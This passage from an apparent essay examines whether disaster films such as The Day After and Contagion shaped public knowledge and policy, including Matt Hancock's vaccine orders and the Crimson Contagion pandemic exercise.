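There is only thin evidence that the film had slow effects on viewers. Six months after the broadcast, the *New York Times* reported on high-school students from New York and Chicago who had met to discuss it. One, about to vote for the first time, said that nuclear weapons would be a major factor and that the film "had something to do with that." Another said that he and his friends considered it a flop and had stopped talking about it within days. A few students' accounts can't show how the film affected the country, and by then any lasting change would have been hard to attribute to one film. In the autumn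 of the broadcast, Sagan and his colleagues had also announced that even a small nuclear war might cause a "nuclear winter", and another film about the aftermath of an attack, *Testament*, reached cinemas within weeks.

The evidence about activists is better. Freeze groups sent out kits for viewing parties and advertised local telephone numbers so that viewers could reach a nearby organiser. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the broadcast. New groups formed because of the film, including Let Lawrence Live, whose candlelight vigil drew more than 500 people in Lawrence, where ABC had shot much of the film. *The Pragmatic Interplay Between Media and Political Policy* (Dawkins, 2021) argues that anti-nuclear organisations used the film to raise awareness and money.

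This evidence shows that the film kept existing campaigners busy for a few weeks, but not that they gained members or influence. The physicians' group said afterwards that more people seemed to want to get involved, but Overpeck points out that it cited no research. Hundreds of thousands of people had demonstrated in New York in June 1982, seventeen months before the film, but the movement was already losing momentum when ABC aired what one campaigner had called free advertising. Membership and donation records from before and after November 1983 would show better than any opinion poll whether the film slowed that decline.

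## Contagion and the public's understanding of COVID-19

Viewers of *The Day After* saw how terrible a nuclear war would be, but learned almost nothing they could use in one. *Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's 2011 film about a pandemic, is more likely to have taught its viewers something useful. They could learn terms such as "social distancing" before they needed them, form a picture of how a pandemic would unfold, and get some practice at being afraid. Knowledge is also easier to test than opinion, because questions such as how a virus spreads have right answers, though viewers can also learn wrong answers from a film.

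### Designing the virus

The screenwriter, Scott Z. Burns, got the idea for *Contagion* from a scene in *The Informant!*, an earlier film he wrote for Soderbergh, in which a man watches an FBI agent cough into a telephone and worries about catching something. Burns sought advice from Larry Brilliant, who had worked on eradicating smallpox, and Brilliant introduced him to Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University. *The Nation's Health*, a public-health newspaper, reported in 2011 that the filmmakers had also visited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

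In 2003 the Chinese government invited Lipkin to Beijing to help with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. *Going Viral*, Blakley and Shin's report on *Contagion*'s audience, quotes an article in which he wrote that the film's deserted streets and food shortages reflected his memories of that trip. He hoped the public and lawmakers would treat the film as a cautionary tale.

*Microbial pathogens in the movies* says the filmmakers wanted the fictional virus, MEV-1, to be as deadly as the Nipah virus and as contagious as mumps, so they crossed Nipah with a real pig virus from the same group as mumps. MEV-1 also reaches humans in a similar way to Nipah. In the last scene, a bulldozer disturbs a colony of bats, and one of them drops a piece of banana in a pig farm. A pig eats it, and a chef in Macau handles the pig and, without washing his hands, shakes hands with an American executive,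 Beth Emhoff.

Emhoff flies home to Minneapolis and dies. Erin Mears, a CDC investigator, finds the people Emhoff met so that they can isolate before infecting others, a practice called contact tracing. In Macau, another investigator reviews the casino's security footage to find out who caught the disease first. A blogger, Alan Krumwiede, falsely claims that he caught the disease and cured himself with forsythia, a herbal remedy, and crowds storm pharmacies to get it.

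In 2020, people from all over the world wrote to Burns to ask how he had known a bat would be involved. He told the *Washington Post* that he had no crystal ball, only access to great expertise. As with *WarGames* and *The Cobra Event*, specialists already knew what was in the story, and the film brought it to people who would never have read their papers.

### R0 with numbers

Mears explains the film's most technical idea, the basic reproduction number or R0 (pronounced "R-nought"), to local officials at a whiteboard. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. She puts seasonal flu at about one and smallpox at more than three. Later MEV-1 mutates and its R0 reaches four.

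Suppose one person brings a virus with an R0 of 2 to a large city. That person infects two others, who together infect four more, and the tenth round of infections adds 1,024 cases. If the R0 is 4, the tenth round adds 4¹⁰, or about a million. Doubling R0 makes that round about a thousand times larger because the difference compounds, which is also why a few extra neutrons matter so much in a bomb.

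R0 also determines how much has to change before an outbreak shrinks. If three-quarters of the city is immune, a person who would have infected four others infects only one, and the number of new cases stops growing. In general, the share who need immunity is 1 − 1/R0, which is 50% for an R0 of 2. Precautions work the same way. Halving everyone's risky contacts would lower the number each person infects from 4 to 2, so cases would still double with every round. Cutting contacts by 80% would lower it to 0.8, and after ten rounds a thousand new cases per round would have fallen to about 107.

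R0 does not measure how quickly a disease spreads. Most early estimates put the R0 of the original form of COVID-19 between 2 and 3. Each round of infections took about five days, so ten rounds took about seven weeks. A virus with the same R0 and two-day rounds would have completed ten in under three weeks.

Krumwiede gets this arithmetic wrong on television. He counts two people, then four, then 16, 256 and 65,000. He is squaring the number each time, and no disease spreads like that. He then says there will be a billion cases in thirty steps, which is correct for doubling. The mistake suits a character who spreads false information, but nobody in the scene corrects him.

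Officials in the film project that one in twelve people on Earth will catch MEV-1 and that 25 to 30% of those will die. In 2011, when the world had about seven billion people, that would have meant about 580 million cases and roughly 145 to 175 million deaths. An uncontrolled virus with an R0 of 4 would infect about 98% of people, so the projection makes sense only if most of the world takes drastic precautions. A vaccine limits the death toll to 26 million by the end of the film.

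### How the film compares with COVID-19

| | *Contagion* | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among those infected | 25–30% | Probably below 1% overall before vaccines, but far higher among old people |
| Spread | Droplets and touched surfaces | Mainly through the air, with surfaces playing a small part |
| Infection without symptoms | Mears mentions it, but almost everyone we see infected soon falls visibly ill | Common, and a major source of new infections |
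| Vaccine | First doses within about five months | Large public campaigns from December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence |
| Shortages | Panic buying, looting and armed robbery | Panic buying and shortages of masks, but little looting |
| Politics | One dishonest blogger leads the opposition, and the public queues for the vaccine | Bitter disputes over masks, closures and vaccines |

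Someone who watched *Contagion* in February 2020 would have had a fair idea of what was coming. *Microbial pathogens in the movies* lists lockdowns, hoarding, social distancing and the race for a vaccine among the things the film foreshadowed. The viewer would also have had a reason to distrust miracle cures some weeks before politicians and celebrities began to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help. *What we may learn*, an article on pandemic fiction, highlights a line in which a CDC official says that people have to come into contact with a disease to fall ill but only need to hear a rumour to become frightened. The official has just secretly warned his fiancée to leave Chicago before the city closes, so a viewer could also have learned why people stop trusting officials.

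Viewers of *Contagion* would have come away overestimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from surfaces. Soderbergh keeps the camera on the things that infected people touch. *New ways*, an essay on pandemics in science fiction, describes a scene in which a virologist in a restaurant suddenly notices the people around him stirring drinks and touching a door handle. The danger of touching things is probably the film's most memorable lesson, and it encourages people to scrub their shopping when opening a window would protect them better. In 2021 the CDC estimated that touching a contaminated surface generally carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching COVID-19.

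The filmmakers don't deserve blame for that mistake, since the authorities were making it too. The World Health Organization announced in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. The technology site 9to5Mac, in an article on the film's new popularity, also told readers that the coronavirus was not airborne and that the point about contaminated objects "applies equally to this virus". Viewers who compared the film with official advice would have found that the two agreed on this point. Any story that experts help to write can pass on their errors along with their knowledge, and it presents those errors more vividly than a leaflet would.

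The visible symptoms may have misled people more. Emhoff has a seizure in her kitchen two days after getting home. When infected people look ill, others know whom to avoid, and investigators have a good chance of reaching their contacts in time. Many people with COVID-19 felt fine while they were passing it on, so tracers were often too late, and people who felt healthy had to accept that they might infect others. One line at a whiteboard was unlikely to prepare viewers for this when almost everything else in the film suggests that contagious people look ill.

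Burns and Soderbergh were too optimistic about how soon a vaccine would be ready, though not about the science. Lipkin defended the film's timetable in 2011 by arguing that researchers could work out within weeks how to provoke immunity to an unfamiliar virus. In 2020 one company settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and manufacturing took most of the following months. In the film a CDC scientist, Ally Hextall, skips the trials by injecting herself with the vaccine and visiting her infected father. It is a good scene, but a viewer might conclude that a braver scientist would do without careful testing.

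### A public that queues for the vaccine

Kelly McGuire, who teaches literature and gender studies, argues in *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism* (2021) that *Contagion* could undermine public health because it makes vaccine acceptance look automatic. In the film, the CDC allots doses by a lottery of birthdays, and people wait eagerly for their date. No one is shown staying at home when their birthday is drawn. The only sceptic is Krumwiede, a fraud, so the audience never has to take honest doubts seriously. McGuire points out that opposition to a COVID-19 vaccine hardened long before there was one, and that it could have been expected from the fight over masks.

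McGuire is right about COVID-19, but the public's behaviour in the film may be fairly realistic for such a deadly virus. If a disease killed more than a quarter of the people who caught it, most vaccine-hesitant people would probably queue for the vaccine too. COVID-19 killed a small proportion of the very large number of people it infected, which left far more room for argument about whether closing schools or taking a new vaccine was worthwhile. The film is a poor guide to that argument because its virus is deadly enough to make such measures clearly worthwhile.

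There is no direct evidence that *Contagion* made anyone complacent or led anyone to refuse a vaccine. McGuire interprets the film and didn't survey its viewers. *Narratives of Outbreak and Survival in English-Language Cinema Prior to COVID-19* (Wade, 2022) didn't survey viewers either. It coded 34 epidemic films from the previous 25 years to understand why some Americans disbelieved the danger, distrusted institutions and defied health advice. Coding films can show which messages were available to an audience, but not which ones people took in.

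*Contagion* is more pessimistic about how people behave in the streets. Looters empty the shops, and Emhoff's husband takes a shotgun from an abandoned house. *Social Responses to Epidemics Depicted by Cinema* warns that panicked mobs make exciting footage but hide the wide range of ways people may react, though it adds that many epidemic films also show people cooperating. *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Smith and Thomas, 2021) notes reports from around the world of stockpiling so excessive that it caused shortages. But most of this was just too much ordinary shopping at once. Viewers who expected mobs had some reason to stockpile early.

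### The surge in early 2020

*Contagion* did well in cinemas in 2011, taking $75.6 million in the United States and Canada, and then sold like any other old film. In December 2019 it was the 270th most-watched older title in the Warner Bros. catalogue. Early in 2020, 9to5Mac reported that it had risen to second. According to Montefiore's *Fact-Checking Contagion*, a New York hospital system's comparison of the film with the new disease, it reached tenth on iTunes and Google searches for the title rose sharply. It later reached seventh. Visits to pirated copies rose by 5,609% from December to January. Stolworthy (2020) reported on the surge for the *Independent* in *Contagion becomes one of most-watched films online in wake of coronavirus pandemic* in the middle of March, when many countries were closing down.

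These ranks and percentages show that many people watched the film, but they don't give the number of viewers. The timing also makes the film an odd case of rehearsal, because a rehearsal has to come before the danger. People in America or Europe who watched in January still had several weeks when a lesson from the film could have helped them prepare. By late March, viewers were comparing the film with a pandemic that was already around them.

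*Catharsis Through Cinema* reports interviews with Italians who watched epidemic films during the lockdown. Some had hoped to understand what was happening, and others came across a film on television. One woman said some moments "seemed exactly what we were living". Not all the viewers who wanted to be better informed expected to learn anything that would help them cope.

The film's popularity worried its makers. Shorty Awards' *Contagion PSA*, an awards entry for the campaign that followed, describes how the public kept comparing the invented virus with the real one while a lot of misinformation was spreading. Columbia's school of public health, which had advised on the film, asked the cast for help. In March, Matt Damon, Kate Winslet, Laurence Fishburne and Jennifer Ehle recorded videos at home, and Damon told viewers that experts had vetted everything they would hear, according to Columbia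 Mailman School of Public Health's *Contagion Team Reunites to Create Coronavirus PSAs*.

Some of the messages corrected the film. Damon, whose character is immune to MEV-1, reminded people that "that was a movie, this is real life", according to TheWrap's *‘Contagion’ Stars Matt Damon, Kate Winslet Share PSAs on Preventing COVID-19 Spread*. He urged them to keep their distance even if they felt healthy, a lesson about hidden infection that the film had barely touched. Other messages repeated the film's focus on hands. Winslet, who plays Mears, gave the standard advice to wash them "like your life depends on it", as quoted in Kennedy's Associated Press report, *Stars of ‘Contagion’ reunite for a PSA*. The videos show how health campaigners used the film's fame, but whether anyone behaved differently after watching them is unknown.

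### Horror fans and feeling prepared

In *Pandemic practice*, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020) tested whether frightening films had given people useful practice for the pandemic. In April 2020 they surveyed Americans through an online recruitment service and analysed the answers of 310. Participants rated how much they liked various kinds of film and reported how many pandemic films they had seen, how well they were coping and whether they had been ready. No suitable scale for coping with a pandemic existed, so the researchers wrote their own. People who took it again a month later got fairly similar scores.

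Horror fans reported less anxiety, irritability, sleeplessness and other distress. Fans of what the researchers called "prepper" films, about zombies, alien invasions or the end of the world, also reported slightly less distress and felt better prepared. People who had never seen a pandemic film felt less prepared than people who had seen several. These results held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, income and personality.

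The effects were small. The published statistics imply that liking prepper films accounted for about 2% of the differences in preparedness that remained after those adjustments, and having seen pandemic films for about 4.5%. Participants also rated their own preparedness. The researchers had reasoned that practice through fiction would help people foresee a pandemic and get supplies early, but given the shortages that Smith and Thomas describe, people who did so could have left others without supplies.

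Scrivner and colleagues call the study correlational and say that the causes need more research. In an interview for PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Scrivner said the idea that horror fans had "practiced" managing their emotions was speculation. He did not yet know whether they were better at wearing masks or keeping their distance.

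An invented example shows how such a result could arise even if films taught nobody anything. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are planners. Planners like pandemic films, so 60% of them have seen one, compared with 20% of everyone else. Half of the planners and a tenth of the others store food before the pandemic, whether or not they have seen a film. The 320 people who have seen one then include 104 who stored food, or about 33%. The 680 who haven't include 116, or 17%. Viewers are nearly twice as likely to have stored food, but only because more of them are planners.

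Researchers can adjust only for the traits they measure. Scrivner and colleagues adjusted for personality, and they also measured morbid curiosity, an interest in learning about dangerous things. Morbidly curious people had watched more pandemic films and found more to enjoy or take an interest in during the pandemic, which could explain why people who were drawn to such films in April 2020 seemed more positive. Morbid curiosity can't explain the link between films and preparedness, because morbidly curious people were no better prepared than anyone else.

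It is also uncertain whether people saw pandemic films before they prepared for COVID-19. The researchers asked in April how many such films people had seen, after *Contagion* had been climbing the charts for three months. Someone who became worried in February might have bought rice and masks first and rented the film later. The survey can't be used to apply the test of exposure because it doesn't establish which came first. The researchers also didn't ask about *Contagion* separately. They did ask whether people had used what they learned from films or novels to deal with COVID-19, but left that item out of the preparedness score because it was too close to the prediction they were testing.

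### What viewers learned from Contagion itself

Two studies looked specifically at *Contagion*, both before COVID-19. Blakley and Shin of the University of Southern California designed and published the first one independently, with funding from Participant Media, which had co-financed the film. They shared an online survey through the company's websites, newsletter and social media between April and September 2014. From 1,007 respondents, they formed 163 pairs, matching someone who had seen the film with someone who hadn't but seemed about equally likely to have seen it.

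The viewers were more likely than non-viewers to know that viruses mutate, and they got more quiz questions about viruses right. They were also more likely to have put together an emergency kit, to have talked to friends and family about viruses, and to be careful about washing their hands. But they were no more likely to cover their coughs, stay at home when ill or avoid touching their faces. If the film affected any habit, it was handwashing, which mattered least for COVID-19.

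Of the viewers Blakley and Shin surveyed, 40% said the film had made them more careful about all four of these habits, but the comparison with non-viewers supports an effect on only one. This is a good reason to distrust people's own accounts of how a film affected them. The proportion of the sample getting a first flu jab rose from 7% in 2011 to 31% in 2013, but the figures for viewers and non-viewers were no different. Without that comparison, researchers might have credited the film with the rise.

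In one result that Participant would not have wanted, viewers were less likely than non-viewers to consider it important to fund vaccine research or quarantine and treatment centres. Nearly everyone rated both very highly, at almost nine out of ten, so the difference may mean little. But it would fit McGuire's worry about complacency, since the film's scientists deliver a vaccine within months with their existing funding.

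Blakley and Shin write in places that watching the film "increased the odds" of some behaviour, but they acknowledge in their notes on method that matching does not allow causal conclusions. The people in each pair may have differed in ways the survey missed. Blakley and Shin also matched people partly on their worry about a pandemic three years after the film came out. If the film had caused some of that worry, matching would have hidden part of its effect. The sample was also unusual, since three-quarters of the viewers were women and nearly all had seen at least one of the company's other films about social problems.

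The second study avoided these difficulties by randomly assigning people to watch one of two videos. *The relative persuasiveness of narrative versus non-narrative health messages*, by Bekalu, Bigman and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment with 627 American adults, none of whom had seen *Contagion* in the previous year. The researchers cut the film down to a four-minute story about how the disease spreads and how to avoid it. They also made a question-and-answer video of the same length, with closely matched information from the American Red Cross. They tested participants before and after viewing.

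| | Film, before | Film, after | Red Cross, before | Red Cross, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.87 | 7.93 | 6.79 | 8.33 |
| Belief that precautions work (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 6.04 | 5.68 | 6.20 |

People who saw the film clip gained about one correct answer, and those who saw the Red Cross video gained about one and a half. The Red Cross group also had slightly more faith afterwards in precautions such as washing hands and avoiding unnecessary travel. The differences between the groups were small but unlikely to be due to chance, and the Red Cross video did better on average across age, sex, race and income groups. Bekalu and colleagues concluded that stories may not be worth the time and money in an emergency. They suggest that stories persuade mainly by overcoming people's resistance, and few people resist advice on avoiding flu.

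This is the best evidence that people can learn facts from *Contagion*, though it has gaps. Every group watched something, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice. The questions were also easy, which left little room to improve. And the clip left out most of what might help people learn from the film, including the hour and a half they spend caring about the characters. Bekalu and colleagues acknowledge that a vivid story might gain an advantage over time, as people forget the plainer version.

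The experiment also gave both videos a captive audience. On these figures, the Red Cross video would need about 70% as many viewers as the film to teach the same total number of facts. *Contagion* sold about nine million tickets in North America alone. Few health videos come near that, so the film's advantage in teaching may simply be that people pay to watch it.

No study seems to have measured what people who watched *Contagion* in 2020 learned about COVID-19, or whether people who had seen it in 2011 behaved differently when the pandemic came. The best-known claim about the film's influence concerns a single viewer, the British health secretary Matt Hancock. To measure its effect on the general public, researchers could have offered the film to a random half of a few thousand people in January 2020, then asked both halves about masks, symptoms and supplies in April. The earlier studies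 can't answer these questions. Bekalu and colleagues tested people immediately after four minutes of film, but people who saw the whole film in cinemas had more than eight years to forget it before the pandemic.

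## Contagion and Britain's vaccine orders

Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary until June 2021, had scientists to tell him how viruses spread, but he supposedly took one planning assumption from *Contagion*, that the greatest pressure would come after regulators approved a vaccine, when everybody wanted it at once. A government that expects this will order plenty of doses, make sure it gets them early and decide in advance who gets vaccinated first, all of which Britain did in 2020.

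### What Hancock said

The story came out on 1 February 2021, when Sky News quoted a former adviser to the health department. "He would keep referring to the end of the film," the adviser said of Hancock. Iacobucci's *Sixty seconds on . . . Contagion*, in the medical journal *BMJ*, repeated the line. IFLScience's *The UK's Vaccine Plan Was Inspired By The Matt Damon Movie Contagion* quotes more of the adviser's account, in which Hancock had expected from the start "an almighty global scramble" for any vaccine.

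Two days later the radio station LBC asked Hancock whether the film was the reason he had ordered 100 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine when advisers had suggested 30 million. PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock Says 'Contagion' Film Helped Guide UK Coronavirus Vaccine Response* has the fullest version of his answer. He said he "wouldn't say that film was my primary source of advice", but that he had known demand would be huge and had insisted on enough doses for every adult. He added that the film's "moment of highest stress" comes after the scientists and manufacturers have done their work, when there is "a huge row about the order of priority". He said he had therefore asked for clinical advice on priorities very early and made it public.

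Hancock described the film and what he had done, but he didn't quite say that the film had caused the large order. Journalists mostly made that link. The headline of ITV News' *Covid* (2021) said that *Contagion* had "inspired" the country's vaccine strategy, and BBC News' *Covid* reported that it had led to the early order of priority. Hancock went a little further on *Good Morning Britain*, where he said the film had given him "insight" into how other countries might respond. But according to The New European, he also said there that he had consulted numerous sources.

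### How the order reached 100 million

Hancock (2025), in *Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock*, described the orders in detail to the public inquiry into the pandemic. On 22 April 2020 officials recommended working with the American company Merck to manufacture the vaccine that Oxford University was developing. Under that arrangement Britain could only "expect" access to the first batches. Hancock was very concerned about a scramble once a vaccine was approved, and particularly that the United States might use its laws to claim the supply. He refused to agree, and Oxford turned to AstraZeneca, which promised Britain exclusive access to the first doses it made there.

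AstraZeneca first offered enough vaccine for 30 million people, but Hancock held out for 100 million doses. Press reports compared this with an offer of 30 million doses, which seems to confuse doses with people. At two doses each, 30 million people need 60 million doses, and they make up a little over half of Britain's roughly 53 million adults. The 100 million doses would cover 50 million people, or nearly all adults.

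The figure of 30 million people also had a medical basis. In April the government had launched the Vaccine Taskforce, a group of industry experts and civil servants who chose vaccines and negotiated with their makers. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist with a background in biochemistry, took charge of it on 6 May. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *21 January 2025* (2025), the transcript of her evidence, she explains that the Taskforce asked the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, the government's statutory advisers, how many people to plan for. On 25 May the committee told it to plan for everyone over 50 and younger adults with severe underlying disease, about 30 million people. Bingham thought the committee should decide who would get vaccines and that her job was to buy them.

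By then the government and AstraZeneca had already agreed outline terms, on 17 May. Hancock and two other ministers approved the purchase of 100 million doses on 19 June. Hancock says that some of the Taskforce wanted to order only for the most vulnerable, and that the briefing for the June meeting was based on a target of 30 to 50 million people. At two doses each, 50 million people would need the 100 million doses he wanted, so officials had at least considered a programme of that size. Hancock nonetheless describes the decision to buy for the whole country as "against advice" in his oral evidence, recorded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *16 January 2025* (2025).

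Hancock's critics confirm that he wanted to vaccinate everyone. Bingham told the *Financial Times* in October 2020 that this was "not going to happen", according to *The Independent*, which also quotes a former Taskforce chairman complaining about Hancock's promises to "vaccinate the whole population". In this disagreement, Hancock was on the side that the film's ending would have favoured, but these critics did not say where he got his aim.

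### Who would go first

Hancock also asked the vaccination committee early for its priorities. It gave interim advice on 12 June and published a version in September, more than two months before Britain approved any vaccine. Care home residents and staff came first, followed by people over 80 and health and social care workers, then everyone else by age and risk. Hancock expected teachers, police officers and students to demand earlier places, and in November the Department for Education argued for giving teachers priority. Ministers kept the clinical order, because ranking people by occupation would have led to more deaths.

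*Contagion* depicts the problem but not this solution. Its birthday lottery gives a healthy 20-year-old the same chance of an early dose as an 85-year-old. In the film's fiercest conflict over the vaccine, villagers hold a World Health Organization investigator hostage to make sure they aren't left until last, which is not quite a dispute about priority.

Other viewers have taken nearly the opposite lesson from the ending. McGuire argues that the film treats the vaccine as the end of the pandemic, after which life largely returns to what it was before. The film supports both readings, since it shows hostage-takers as well as orderly queues. A viewer who took away only the scramble for vaccines may already have been worried about one.

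Britain would probably have had a priority list without the film, because the committee normally advises on who should get a vaccine. If the film had an effect, it was on the timing.

### A convenient answer

In *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, the political journalist Stephen Bush (2021) suspected that Hancock gave a "folksy and relatable" answer about a hit film partly to avoid a political problem. Bush points out that for most of 2020 Hancock was one of the few ministers who consistently expected science to provide a way out, and some of his colleagues thought him wildly over-optimistic and a bit ridiculous. By February 2021 he had been proved right, but he couldn't say so without implying that the prime minister had understood the danger less well. That would have pleased people who disliked the Conservatives and damaged his party and his career.

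Bush doesn't claim that the answer was untrue. He also sees nothing wrong with it if it was true, since the scientists who worked on *Contagion* had hoped the film would influence people in Hancock's position.

The former adviser had already told Sky News about the film when LBC asked Hancock about it, so Hancock didn't invent the story to get out of a difficult interview. That partly answers Bush, though the adviser may have been a loyal friend, and an anonymous source is hard to assess. Bush also overstates his case by calling the film story the only answer available. Hancock gave a good answer that embarrassed nobody when he said in the same interview that demand was bound to be huge and his job was to protect the British public.

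### Why the match helps and the witness doesn't

The claim that Contagion had an influence is stronger than most such claims because the assumption is specific. Any pandemic film could persuade a minister that vaccines matter, but far fewer would suggest that the trouble gets worse once a vaccine exists. Much of the government was worried that no vaccine would arrive, which gave officials little reason to plan for a queue for doses. Experts told Bingham in April 2020 that even a vaccine already in clinical trials had only about a 15% chance of success, and Hancock says the general view in the prime minister's office was not to expect one at all.

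Some of Britain's decisions match the film more closely than others. Exclusive access to the first doses and an early priority list both deal directly with the scramble for vaccine at the end of the film. The order for 100 million doses, which got most of the headlines, deals with the related danger that half of adults would not get this vaccine at all. A bigger total order does little to settle who gets a dose in the first month, because that depends on how fast the factories deliver.

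The evidence that Hancock had the film in mind is much thinner. It comes from Hancock and one unnamed adviser, who both spoke after the decisions had turned out well. Neither is known to have said when Hancock watched it. If he really kept mentioning the ending from the start, he must have seen it before the negotiations in April and May, but no dated document shows this. The interview took place days after the European Union had threatened to restrict vaccine exports in a dispute over AstraZeneca's deliveries, when anyone looking back at *Contagion* would have been inclined to remember the scramble for vaccines.

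Hancock never mentions the film in his 67-page statement to the inquiry, which cites 187 exhibits. He may have left it out, since he was answering the inquiry's questions and people had mocked him for the LBC interview. But he does credit a tweet with influencing another vaccine decision. In December 2020 one of his political advisers showed him a tweet by Keith Klugman, an American epidemiologist, who argued for using all the early supplies as first doses and giving second doses later. Hancock asked for urgent advice on 21 December, and the government announced the change nine days later. In the statement he quotes the tweet, gives its date, names the adviser and cites an estimate that the policy saved more than 10,000 lives. There is no comparable record for *Contagion*.

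Hancock's memoir, *Pandemic Diaries*, can't fill the gap. He wrote it after the events, with the journalist Isabel Oakeshott, so even an entry about the film would be a later recollection in diary form. A message from the spring of 2020 would be much better evidence, and one could still turn up, since Oakeshott later gave a large collection of his messages to the *Telegraph*.

Hancock also had many other reasons to expect a scramble for vaccines. In 2019 he had asked the Treasury for £200 million to bring vaccine manufacturing to Britain, and his department had studied medicine supplies closely in case the country left the European Union without a deal. By April 2020 governments were competing for masks and ventilators. Hancock told the inquiry that he had worried most about the Trump administration and had therefore stopped the Oxford vaccine from going to the United States. His arguments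 for vaccinating everyone didn't depend on the film either. In September 2020 he said that protecting only the vulnerable would leave the virus free to spread and that the public wouldn't accept it.

These alternatives don't fully explain why Hancock reached a different conclusion from his colleagues, who had also seen the fight over masks. The film might explain some of the difference, but so might his job, his unusual confidence that a vaccine would work, or the time he had already spent on vaccine supply.

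The film probably reinforced a worry that Hancock already had. Unlike Reagan and Clinton, he doesn't seem to have asked anyone whether the story could come true. The film may have helped him most in arguments. According to the adviser, he kept citing the ending to other people. Many of them would have seen the film by then, and a familiar scene is a quick way to explain why an order should be larger.

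### What the doses achieved

Hancock correctly expected very high demand for vaccines, and that assumption served Britain well. In July 2020 a junior minister showed him research suggesting that up to a fifth of people might refuse a vaccine, but a year later about 88% of adults had taken a first dose. McGuire's complaint that *Contagion* makes acceptance look automatic is still a fair general warning.

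The larger AstraZeneca order mattered less than it might have because the Taskforce also bought other vaccines. According to Civil Service World, it secured 367 million doses of seven vaccines, including 40 million from Pfizer and BioNTech. With those 40 million, a smaller AstraZeneca order of 60 million would also have covered 50 million people. Nobody could have known this in May 2020, when either vaccine might have failed, so the extra doses were still sensible insurance.

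Buying several vaccines was the more important insurance, and nobody could have learned this from the film, because the one vaccine it shows being developed works. If each of seven vaccines had a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work was about 68% (1 − 0.85⁷). Bingham gives much of the credit for Britain's early start to manufacturers who began preparing to produce the vaccine months before there was a contract.

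Hancock's approach also protected Britain from the scramble without reducing it, since a dose reserved for one country isn't available to another. AstraZeneca did sell its vaccine at cost during the pandemic, and Bingham believes it saved more lives worldwide than any other. But she told the inquiry that Britain was slow to share its supply and was not among the ten largest vaccine donors in 2021.

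## Forgotten stories, wrong lessons and the problem of picking cases

People discuss *Contagion*'s influence on Britain's vaccine orders because an adviser mentioned it to a journalist. The other famous cases became known in much the same way, because somebody said a story had mattered. A list of such cases can't show how often stories help, because people remember and count only the apparent successes, which is a selection effect. The list also tends to leave out stories that did harm by teaching the wrong lesson.

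### How a story gets onto the list

In the series *Reel Impact*, the screenwriter Frank Deese writes about films and television programmes that changed history, so the series leaves out those that changed nothing. His article on the nuclear thriller *The China Syndrome* begins with Szilard reading a newspaper in London.

While preparing the *Bulletin*'s issue on doomsday films, Drollette noticed that nearly all the potential authors mentioned certain titles. The issue deliberately included films that few people noticed at first. One was *The War Game*, a 47-minute film about nuclear war that the BBC commissioned and then withdrew because it was too painful to watch. But even that film got into the issue because it later became famous. The issue leaves out films that stayed obscure, which probably far outnumber those that became famous.

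Officials also have reasons to credit a film that made little difference. A film makes a good anecdote, as Hancock's interview showed, and is easier to explain than a committee paper. Interviewers are also unlikely to ask ministers about films that had no effect.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 stories each reach an official who later makes a decision about the danger in the story, and 10% of the stories affect the decision. Officials credit the story in 60% of those cases. They also credit it in 20% of the rest, because they misremember or because they like the anecdote.

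| | Official credits the story | Official doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story mattered | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Story didn't matter | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 stories that officials credit, 60 mattered, so an official's credit raises the probability that a story mattered from 10% to 25%. That is evidence of influence, but three quarters of the stories on a list compiled from such statements would not have mattered.

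The length of the list is also a poor guide to how many stories mattered. If only 10 of the 1,000 stories mattered, instead of 100, officials would credit 6 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990. The list would have 204 stories instead of 240, a drop of only 15% when the number of influential stories had fallen by 90%.

The list would also miss some stories that did affect a decision. The table includes 40 such stories that got no credit, as Daniel and Musgrave would expect of thrillers that officials are embarrassed to cite. They would be hard to find among the 720 that had no effect and got no credit.

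None of this weakens a case with good evidence of its own. Clinton's questions about *The Cobra Event* are well documented, however many other novels he ignored. The selection effect matters when someone concludes from a few such cases that stories usually help. To test that conclusion, researchers would have to choose the stories before looking for their effects. Wade's 34 epidemic films might be a reasonable start, but nobody seems to have checked what each one changed.

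### Crimson Contagion

By 2020 the public had seen decades of fiction about deadly diseases, and American officials had just rehearsed a pandemic in far more detail than any film could. In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many other organisations. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario, in which tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home on their flights. The first American cases appear in Chicago. The exercise picked up the scenario 47 days later, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

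The players found many of the problems that would matter a few months later. HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them for their help. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or syringes, and imports wouldn't fill the gap because other countries would be trying to buy them too. States didn't know how to request federal supplies. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, each sent the White House its own briefings, so it was unclear which were official.

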